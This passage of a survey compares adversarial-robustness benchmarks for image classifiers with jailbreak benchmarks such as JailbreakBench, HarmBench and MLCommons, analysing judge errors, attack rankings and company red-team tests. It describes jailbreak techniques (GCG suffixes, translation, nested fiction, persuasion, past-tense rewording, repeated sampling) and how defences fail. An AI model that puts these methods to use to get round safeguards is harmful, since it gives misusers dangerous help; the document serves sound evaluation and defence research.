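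Bunzel compared each network with the best ordinary classifier on record for the same pictures, and with an ordinary network of the same design. He found a match of the second kind for 184 networks. For 90 of them, he had a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture. For the other 94, he substituted a related one. The table gives the average number of percentage points by which the robust networks fell short:

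| Ranking | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Behind the best ordinary classifier | Behind the same or a related architecture | Behind exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 networks) |
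| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 networks) |

Comparisons between exactly matched classifiers are the best evidence of how much robust training lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs or far more training data, so comparing robust classifiers with them doesn't isolate the effect of robust training. That comparison is still relevant to a buyer who could choose any classifier.

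The substitutes cause problems. For the 70-layer networks that lead on CIFAR-10, Bunzel used a smaller 40-layer network with 95.34% accuracy. An ordinary 28-layer network reaches 96.0%, so the true loss for the largest networks is probably a little higher than he reports. On CIFAR-100, there seems to be an outright error. VanillaBench puts the leading network, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points behind its substitute, which implies that the substitute scores 95.34%. That is exactly the 40-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task with ten classes instead of 100. An ordinary 28-layer network manages only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The loss of 13.96 points from exact matches is therefore more trustworthy than the 17.47, although it covers only ten networks. (Some of the paper's figure captions are wrong as well. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy.)

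The newest robust networks lose less clean accuracy than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, the ten most robust average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap, at 4.27 points. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.94%, 13.06 points below the best ordinary classifier.

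Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Take an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that gets 96% of unaltered pictures right and every attacked picture wrong. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues gets 93.68% and 73.71% right. If q is the share of pictures that an attacker has altered, the two do equally well when

96 · (1 − q) = 93.68 · (1 − q) + 73.71 · q

which gives a q of about 3%. With fewer attacks than that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. For an average robust ImageNet network and an ordinary one that is 8.52 points more accurate, the break-even point is about 15%. These sums treat every mistake as equally costly, but an attacker will usually choose the pictures on which a mistake does the most harm.

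## Language-model benchmarks built on the same pattern

In 2021, Croce and colleagues wrote that RobustBench's structure should carry over to other fields, including language. Three years later, five of RobustBench's eight developers helped build a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The new benchmark reuses part of RobustBench's structure, but not the fixed perturbation budget or the fixed attack.

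### JailbreakBench

*JailbreakBench*, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), introduced the new benchmark. Its twelve authors include five from RobustBench, who are the four joint first authors (Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag and Debenedetti) and Flammarion. RobustBench's other three authors, Hein, Mittal and Chiang, did not take part. The other seven JailbreakBench authors were Tramèr, who had led the thirteen-defence study, and six researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, one of whom had advised on RobustBench's name.

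Chao and colleagues credit RobustBench in two places. They cite it as an example of a single platform for testing robustness and tracking progress, and they built their leaderboard from its code. They add that language models pose a new problem, because researchers have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. An image classifier's answer is either the correct class or not. For a language model, the attacker's task is to

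find a prompt P such that Judge( LLM(P), G ) = True

Here G is the harmful goal, LLM(P) is the model's answer to the prompt P, and the judge is a person or program that decides whether the answer achieves G. The formula has no ε, and P can be any text of any length.

The benchmark instead fixes the goals, which are 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The team wrote 55 of them and took the rest from earlier collections. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The harmless requests serve roughly the same purpose as clean accuracy does for classifiers. They check that a model is still useful, since one that refuses everything can't be jailbroken.

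To choose a judge, the team compared six candidates on 300 answers that three experts had labelled. A simple rule that looks for set phrases agreed with the experts' majority label 56.0% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed 90.3% of the time and Llama-3-70B 90.7%. The team chose Llama-3-70B, partly because its weights are public, so nobody can change it without notice. Submitted attacks and defences are not allowed to use the judge, which makes it harder to tune them to its mistakes.

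The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack succeeds. The first tests covered four models and four attacks. Against Llama-2, three of the attacks succeeded on 0%, 0% and 3% of the requests. The fourth, which combines a hand-written template with random search, succeeded on 90%. Three of RobustBench's developers had designed this attack, and all three had also worked on Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack. Without the fourth attack, the test would have greatly overstated Llama-2's robustness, as a cross-entropy attack does for a network with vanishing gradients. Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

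The benchmark stores attack artefacts, meaning each attack's prompts and settings, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. Many earlier researchers had withheld their prompts to prevent misuse. Chao and colleagues argue that most attack code was already public and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models. They shared their results with leading AI companies before publication.

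### Part by part

| Part | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threat model | Yes: a norm and a budget for each ranking | No: any prompt, with or without access to the model's weights, but attackers can't change the developer's standing instructions or write the start of the answer |
| Fixed attack | AutoAttack on every entry | None |
| Restrictions on entries | Useful gradients, no randomness, no optimization loop | Any defence, but new models must be publicly available, and the maintainers flag entries that refuse more than 90% of harmless requests |
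| Independent rerun | Maintainers run AutoAttack on the submitted weights | Submitters run the shared test software, and maintainers may check the answers by hand |
| Best-known column | Yes | No: each attack has its own row |
| Model library | More than 80 robust networks by 2021 | Standard access to four models, code for five defences, and the stored prompts |

Chao and colleagues deliberately standardized how people test defences but not the attacks, because they expected a good attack to differ from one defence to the next. Tramèr and colleagues had taken the same position in 2020. Leaving the attacks open also brings back the weakness of RobustML, the earlier website that relied on outsiders to refute developers' claims. If nobody designs an attack for a new defence, its figures come only from attacks designed for something else.

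The stored prompts partly make up for the missing rerun. Anyone can resubmit them to the same open-weight model and should get nearly the same result, although the team found differences of 1 to 3 percentage points between running some models locally and through a cloud service. But companies can change closed models at any time. One attack had a 47% success rate on GPT-3.5, but after the team released its prompts, the attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches.

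### Transferred attacks on the baseline defences

JailbreakBench's first results for defences come from a much weaker test than RobustBench's. AutoAttack attacks each submitted network directly, whereas Chao and colleagues reused prompts produced for an undefended model, unchanged, on the same model with a defence added.

These are the success rates for the attack that combines a template with random search:

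| Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| Perplexity filter (rejects improbable text) | 88% | 73% | 61% | 70% |
| SmoothLLM (tries several randomly altered copies) | 68% | 0% | 4% | 56% |
| Removing words that aren't in a dictionary | 91% | 0% | 11% | 46% |
| Erase-and-Check (inspects shortened versions of the prompt) | 24% | 25% | 8% | 10% |
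| Replacing 5% of words with synonyms | 2% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

The last row probably overstates how well the defence works. Swapping one word in twenty seems to stop nearly every attack, which Chao and colleagues call "surprisingly effective", but this is probably because the stored prompts depend on their exact wording, so almost any change spoils them. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for prompts that still work after the swaps. Athalye and colleagues broke another defence, random resizing of images, in this way in 2018.

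SmoothLLM's own theory depends on the same fragility. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, collects the model's answers and returns one that agrees with the majority on whether the attack worked. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, his doctoral thesis, calculates how often this stops an attack. If α is the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, then

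probability of stopping the attack = sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

Here N/2 is rounded up, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99% of the time. If a sturdier attack prompt lowers α to 0.3, the defence succeeds only 15% of the time. The proof assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack, but an adaptive attacker would try to write a prompt that still works after those changes.

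Robey calls adaptive attacks the "gold standard" and ran one on SmoothLLM. It was no more effective against SmoothLLM than attacks designed for undefended models. But Robey couldn't compute gradients through SmoothLLM, so he optimized the attack on a differentiable substitute and then used the result against SmoothLLM. This is better evidence than reusing old prompts, though it isn't a direct attack. RobustBench would have excluded SmoothLLM because it is randomized.

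Chao and colleagues acknowledge that transferred attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and so an upper bound on robustness. They describe their test as possibly the simplest kind. The data sheet for their requests lists testing a defence with existing attacks alone as an unsuitable use. The table is therefore best read as a starting point for attackers. Carlini criticized the DEEPSEC platform in 2019 for a similar shortcut with images, but its developers, unlike Chao and colleagues, had presented their results as a comparison of defences.

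### HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was published two months before JailbreakBench and, unlike JailbreakBench, uses a fixed set of attacks. Its mainly American team came from the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft, and none of them had worked on RobustBench.

HarmBench is much larger than JailbreakBench. It has 510 harmful requests, 110 of which include a picture. In the first tests, the team ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. The team published 100 of the requests for developing methods and 410 for the final test, and forbids tuning an attack or defence on the test requests.

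Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine incompatible test set-ups in earlier papers. One overlooked setting was the maximum length of the answer the model produced for the judge to read. Changing it could alter the measured success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens (words or parts of words). JailbreakBench uses 150, so the two benchmarks' success rates aren't directly comparable even for the same attack. The benchmarks also use different judges. HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time on HarmBench's data and 78% on JailbreakBench's.

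HarmBench's main finding was that no attack worked well on every model and no model resisted every attack, which is a good reason to run several attacks, as AutoAttack does. But HarmBench ranks models by the attacks' average success rate, and an average can hide an attack that always works. Carlini had also criticized DEEPSEC for averaging over attacks.

Contrary to what earlier research had suggested, Mazeika and colleagues did not find that larger models were harder to jailbreak within six model families, with sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Jailbreaking difficulty varied widely between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

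The team also adapted adversarial training to language models. During training, a gradient-guided attack searches for prompts that make the model likely to begin a harmful answer. Two of the training losses are

away loss = −log( 1 − p(harmful opening) )

toward loss = −log p(refusal)

The away loss is 2.3 if the attack raises the probability of the harmful opening to 0.9, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. The toward loss rewards a refusal, and a third loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful. The attack took 20 minutes per prompt on a data-centre GPU, so the team kept a pool of 180 prompts and improved a few at each training step instead of starting over.

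After this training, the attack it had used succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2. The gain was smaller against attacks that worked in a different way. In image classification, training against PGD had held up fairly well against later attacks, but those attacks all had to stay within the same small limit on changes to the image. Mazeika and colleagues say that adversarial training makes an image classifier's output smoother around each picture, but that it has to restrict what a language model can output at all, whatever the input.

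### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

The newest of these projects comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for speed tests of AI hardware. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the version released in October 2026. Maple is at the University of Warwick, and his co-authors include staff of Qualcomm, NVIDIA and Microsoft.

Its central measure is the Resilience Gap:

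Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

The testers first give the model each of 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, in plain form. They then rewrite each request with known types of attack and submit it again under the same settings. If a model gives safe answers to 95% of plain requests and 80% of rewritten ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. Comparing the two rates separates the effect of the attacks from harmful answers the model would have given anyway. RobustBench readers can make a similar comparison by subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy.

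Version 0.5, from October 2025, introduced the gap and the paired design. The version 0.7 paper, from February 2026, added a classification of attacks into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms but reported no test results. Version 1.0 adds written rules for choosing requests and models, and a new scoring standard that separately rates whether each answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help.

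The models are eight open-weight systems that Maple and colleagues chose mainly by number of downloads, with at most one per company in each size class. Overall, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. These are some of the results by category:

| Category | Resilience Gap in points | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
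| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The models refused most reliably when requests involved violent crimes and weapons, and the attacks weakened refusals most in those categories. The samples are small, though. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three answers out of 192, from eight models given 24 requests each. Maple and colleagues also selected requests that most models in a preliminary test had handled safely but at least two had not, so the rates don't describe harmful requests in general.

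Version 0.5 reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed in version 1.0, so the fall to 7.57 isn't evidence of progress. In version 1.0, the three models with up to 31 billion weights had an average gap of about 21 points. The five larger models must therefore have averaged close to zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. This doesn't refute HarmBench's finding about size, since the large and small models mostly come from different companies. One of the small models was also used to develop the attacks, which may have exaggerated its gap.

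A negative gap is impossible on RobustBench. The unaltered picture lies within the budget, so a network that misclassifies it also fails the robustness test on that picture, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The MLCommons figure is an average over attacks, like HarmBench's ranking, and it leaves out the plain request. Maple and colleagues averaged over eleven attacks after dropping one that the judge couldn't assess properly. The negative gaps could mean that the models recognized the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave answers that the judge misread, and Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which.

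The judge, a group of language models, is the weakest part of the benchmark. On answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because they would produce an overall unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the reported rate was 18.65% even under attack. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge, with fewer plain refusals among them. The judge's error rate on the benchmark's own answers is unknown, so differences of a few points between models or categories mean little.

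MLCommons also shows its attack prompts, attack code and judge only to approved auditors and researchers. Maple and colleagues argue that developers can train against public prompts and tune models to a public judge, which raises scores without making the models safer. That is a real risk for any benchmark of this type, but secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the test or showing that a better attack would have had a higher success rate. RobustBench benefited most from this kind of outside check.

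### Maintenance and use in late 2026

MLCommons is the only one of the three with clear evidence of active development. It plans a version 1.1 with more human-labelled answers, a better judge and more attacks.

HarmBench is still used as a reference, but the copy of its code page on Ecosyste.ms lists nothing newer than the 1.0 release of February 2024. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a standardized benchmark and recommends it for repeated rounds of safety training.

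According to its data sheet, JailbreakBench's set of requests dates from June 2024 and will receive corrections but no major updates. Other researchers quickly adopted its requests, judge instructions and stored prompts, and Maple and colleagues still treat it as one of the main benchmarks to compare with. Its four original target models are now several generations old. Developers can run the same requests on a current model, but the stored prompts were made to attack the old models, so a low success rate for those prompts would be weak evidence that the current model is robust.

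## Why no attack has become the default for language models

Language models don't fully meet any of the conditions that helped AutoAttack become the usual test for image classifiers. Researchers could state exactly how much an attacker may change a picture, and every test picture had one correct label. Gradients usually led towards adversarial examples. Developers shared their trained networks, and one data-centre GPU could finish the test within a day.

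Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025, accepted at ICML 2026) that attacks on language models pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones, and that another decade of work may produce little. The paper covers six research areas and lists seven difficulties, six of which apply to jailbreaks, its first case study.

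### No natural budget

A limit on changes made sense for pictures because the correct answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. Researchers needed a rule that kept the altered picture close to the original, and a limit of 8/255 did this well enough. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, because developers want a model never to give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the prompt.

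This leaves evaluators to decide which attacks count. Someone could type in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, but the output would reveal no new weakness. Attackers who have the weights can also retrain the model or delete parts of it. Nobody would count such changes as an attack on an image classifier, because anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers. But an attacker who wants dangerous instructions can use an altered language model that provides them, even if it has lost other abilities.

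Evaluators of language models also can't rely on the 2019 guidelines' check that an attack with a large enough budget reduces any classifier to guessing. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt. A failed attack could therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

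One alternative is to limit the attacker's effort. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, records each attack's running time and its number of queries and arithmetic operations. It counts the work of finding a prompt separately from the work of collecting many answers to it, because some attacks consist almost entirely of the first and others of the second. These records make attacks easier to compare, but researchers have not agreed on a standard limit like the 8/255 used for image classifiers.

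Published comparisons show why a limit is needed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older one. The new attack collected 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the older attack got one answer. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

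1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes the wording more random. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best succeeded on 88% of requests with about 50 attempts at each, while plain requests succeeded on 31% with one attempt. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

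### Weak gradients, closed models and high costs

An attacker can raise a pixel value from 120 to 121 and see whether the loss rises. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change a token such as "cat" by a small amount and must replace it with another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known white-box attack, therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, tries many replacements within that string, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure, I can help you with that".

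Even that goal is a stand-in, because a model can begin this way and then say nothing useful. Rando and colleagues describe the search as close to random and say that human experts often find the best jailbreaks, using role-play, long conversations or social pressure. With image classifiers, automated attacks easily outperform people. This part of their argument may soon be out of date, given the white-box attacks that AI agents designed in *Claudini*.

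The search also takes a lot of compute. A typical GCG run tests 512 candidate prompts at each of 250 steps, or 128,000 for a single request, and the smaller target models have around 7 billion weights. AutoAttack makes about 9,700 passes per image, through networks that rarely have more than a few hundred million weights.

Small programming errors can change the results too. GCG works on tokens, but a real user can only type text, and typing text can't produce some token sequences. Earlier tools checked the added string alone and missed cases where its first token would merge with the end of the request. Across 3,000 GCG runs, *AdversariaLLM*'s stricter check rejected 2% more candidates than existing tools, and the difference affected 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to how the software handles tokens, the stricter check raised the measured success rate by up to 28% on some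 models, with the same attack, weights and requests. According to *AdversariaLLM*, researchers have also been slow to adopt shared toolboxes and often write their own code.

Many of the most widely used models are closed, so outsiders can't compute gradients. If an attack stops working after an update, they also can't tell whether the model has become more robust or a filter now detects that attack. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period. They also recommend studying open-weight models, which is more attractive now that these include large systems such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, both of which were in the October 2026 MLCommons benchmark.

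Schwinn and colleagues expected these costs to discourage outsiders from re-testing defences on the scale seen with images. But in October 2025 *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported that most of the twelve published defences it examined failed under adaptive testing. Earlier evaluations of most of the twelve had reported near-zero success for attackers.

### No certain label

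A jailbreak test depends on a judge instead of a correct label, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Most researchers use a language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues object that this is circular, because it relies on another model, with weaknesses of its own, to define harm. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge could score almost perfectly and still fail on the answers the judge gets wrong.

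A fallible judge also undermines the logic behind robust accuracy. AutoAttack's result is an upper bound because every success it counts is a real misclassification. A judge can count a success that never happened, so the measured success rate may be too high as well as too low. This risk grows with repeated attempts if, as in AutoAttack, one success is enough. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an attacker collects 100 independent harmless answers to a request, the chance of at least one false success is about 63%.

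An invented example shows how two judges can reverse a ranking. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 100 jailbreak prompts to two models and gets these answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 40 |
| Confused answers that help nobody | 10 | 50 |
| Useful harmful answers | 30 | 10 |
| Success rate if the judge counts everything except refusals | 40% | 60% |
| Success rate if the judge counts only useful harmful answers | 30% | 10% |

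The first judge finds B more vulnerable, and the second finds A three times as vulnerable as B. If the evaluator cares about useful harmful answers, the first judge's mistakes are the 10 confused answers from A and the 50 from B. Chouldechova and colleagues give a general formula for the effect of such mistakes:

expected measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The first judge detects every real success, so its TPR is 1 for both models. Its FPR is 10/70 for A and 50/90 for B, which gives the 40% and 60% in the table. If the judge had the same TPR and FPR for every model, and its TPR were higher than its FPR, it would on average still rank the models correctly.

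Reporting a judge's overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking judges separately for each model and each attack, which few studies do.

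The requests can be faulty too. In the set of 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues reused, the category for political activities contained ten requests that were supposed to violate company policies. They found that answering was clearly against OpenAI's policy for one request, borderline for seven and plainly allowed for two. The test counts a model's answers to those last two as failures, even though the policy allows them.

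### How accurate the judges are

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set. A classifier trained for the task detected 97.4% of the successful attacks, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were real successes. Three general language models detected between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks. The measured success rate on the same answers would therefore be roughly ten times as high with the most sensitive of the three as with the least sensitive.

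*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an even worse result. It compares the verdicts of four specialized judges with human labels collected for more than 6,000 answers from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. On some requests, they were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

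That result exaggerates how often judges fail in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognize. However, an attack's success rate counts the flagged answers, so false alarms inflate it. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request, seemed to be the most effective in one comparison but was the least effective after a correction for false alarms.

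### Rankings that depend on the judge

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much such choices affect a ranking of attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using the same 50 harmful requests. They scored the results in three ways. The first counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences. In the third, a larger Qwen3 model follows written instructions to judge whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

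These are the average success rates over the three target models for half of the attacks:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language, such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting by a second model over several rounds (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested science-fiction scenes (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
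| Persuasive wording (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help an attacker. The trained classifier gives translation far more successes than the Qwen3 judge does, but gives the science-fiction scenes none, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient than the judge.

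The number of attempts also changed which attack ranked higher. Under the original settings, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request succeeded 64% of the time on Vicuna, as scored by the Qwen3 judge, compared with 32% for the science-fiction scenes. The researchers then allowed both attacks five answers per request, which was fewer than before for rephrasing and more for the fictional scenes. Rephrasing fell to 16% and the fictional scenes rose to 66%. Rephrasing also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole change.

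In a further test, Llama 2 received each of the 50 requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. Every request produced at least one answer without a refusal phrase, but the Qwen3 judge found a successful answer for only half of the requests. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. A model that refuses a request once may therefore comply when sent it again, but checking only for refusal phrases greatly exaggerates how often this happens.

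The study is small. Nguyen and colleagues ran the main experiment only once and didn't check their Qwen3 judge against independent human labels. The same model wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which may have helped that attack rank first under the Qwen3 judge. The reversals concern attacks rather than models, and Vicuna was the most vulnerable model under all three methods. But anyone assembling a standard set of attacks has to know which ones are strong, and the answer here was different under each method.

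Niloy and Rahaman (November 2026) found in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* that rankings of models can change too. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven open-weight models, 50 for each of five families of attack. Their main judge, Microsoft's Phi-4 model, sorted the answers by content. A simpler judge counted an answer as a successful attack if it was at least 50 characters long and contained no listed refusal phrase.

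| Model | Rule-based judge | Phi-4 judge, some harmful content | Phi-4 judge, usable harmful content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable model under the rule-based judge and the second safest under the main one. Much of this reversal occurs because the rule-based judge recognized refusals such as "I can't" only when they used a straight apostrophe. It therefore counted at least 49 of this model's refusals, which used curly apostrophes, as successful attacks. Without them, the model's attack success rate would be at most 21.2%, and Mistral-7B would be the most vulnerable under both judges.

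The main judge, Phi-4, also has weaknesses. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, it received only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it graded Phi-4's own answers. Even with one judge, the ranking depends on what counts as a successful attack. Phi-4 ranks fifth for vulnerability if any harmful content counts and second if only usable content counts, although the second-place ranking is based on just seven answers. The study is good evidence that an unchecked judge can distort a ranking, but weak evidence about which of these models is safest.

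### Whether an imperfect common test would help

These problems don't rule out a common minimum test. AutoAttack was imperfect too, but it exposed 13 large overestimates of robustness in 2020. Rando and colleagues consider the objection that researchers could also define artificial problems for text, such as limiting an attacker to a fixed-length prefix or a few changes to a sentence. In this view, the field has chosen to study realistic attackers instead, which may be a sign of maturity. Rando and colleagues still recommend narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, because researchers can measure progress on them.

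Their paper's title overstates its evidence. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that most still fail against a determined attacker. They also doubt that researchers can measure progress reliably, which is a good reason to distrust claims of progress but doesn't show that there has been none.

Schwinn and colleagues give a similar diagnosis but focus more on remedies, including public leaderboards and simpler goals. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when the prompt contains a hidden phrase. The evaluator would then know in advance that a successful attack exists, and could search the model's output for the key instead of using a judge. The retrained-network check for "Ensemble everything everywhere" relied on the same idea.

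Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such puzzles could draw attention away from real attacks. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense bypassed the safeguards of most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. A test based on secret keys would probably have missed it too. Such a test could still show whether a new search method is better than an old one, which would help anyone choosing attacks for a broader test.

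The MLCommons benchmark, which uses one set of attacks on every model, is a more realistic attempt at a common test. To reduce the effect of judging errors, Maple and colleagues base most grades on a model's unsafe rate divided by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor", and a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". They acknowledge that errors may not cancel out if they differ between models, but dividing doesn't remove the errors even when the error rates are identical. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 5% for the reference and 20% for another model, a ratio of 4. With a judge that detects 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates would be 13.5% and 24%. The ratio would fall to about 1.8, which keeps the models in the right order but raises the grade from "Poor" to "Fair".

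A minimum test would therefore be more useful for refuting claims than for ranking models. Suppose a developer reports that attacks on a new defence succeed 1% of the time, but the automated judge in a standard test flags 40 successes in 100 requests. People can check those 40 answers by hand. If they find that 25 are harmful, the developer's figure is badly wrong for that set of requests, however unreliable the judge is. A low success rate would prove much less, as is also true for image classifiers.

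A standard test for language models would have to generate new prompts for each model, as AutoAttack generates new altered pictures for each classifier, because developers can train against a fixed list. But a public program that reliably produces new jailbreaks would also help people who want to misuse models, whereas altered CIFAR-10 pictures pose no comparable risk.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) states that no equivalent of AutoAttack exists for jailbreaks and proposes a candidate. To become the default, a jailbreak test would probably need a record like AutoAttack's of breaking published defences, with people checking a sample of the attacks counted as successful.

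## What AI developers and official evaluators report

Large AI companies have no default attack to run, so each designs its own tests of resistance to misuse and describes them in a system card or model card, a document published alongside a new model. These tests often cover more than the model itself, because the public version usually runs behind classifiers, which here means separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

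### The companies' tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes an automated test called rewind-attacker. The attacker is a language model without safeguards that plays a human tester seeking help with a cyberattack. It can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times, learns when a request is blocked, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it.

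This design avoids two weaknesses of the public jailbreak benchmarks. The limit of 400 calls restricts the attacker's effort, somewhat as ε restricts the change to an image. The automatic check tests for a working result, so the score depends much less on a judge's opinion of an answer. Anthropic changed some of the tasks for this round and ran the new version eight times on each of four Claude models. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. But the test is internal, and the results cover only Anthropic's models.

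Three outside firms also attacked Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700. Gray Swan used an automated attacker that it trains on a range of known strategies. The attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes, and it got useful information for two, both from the second group. None of the firms got a working cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone.

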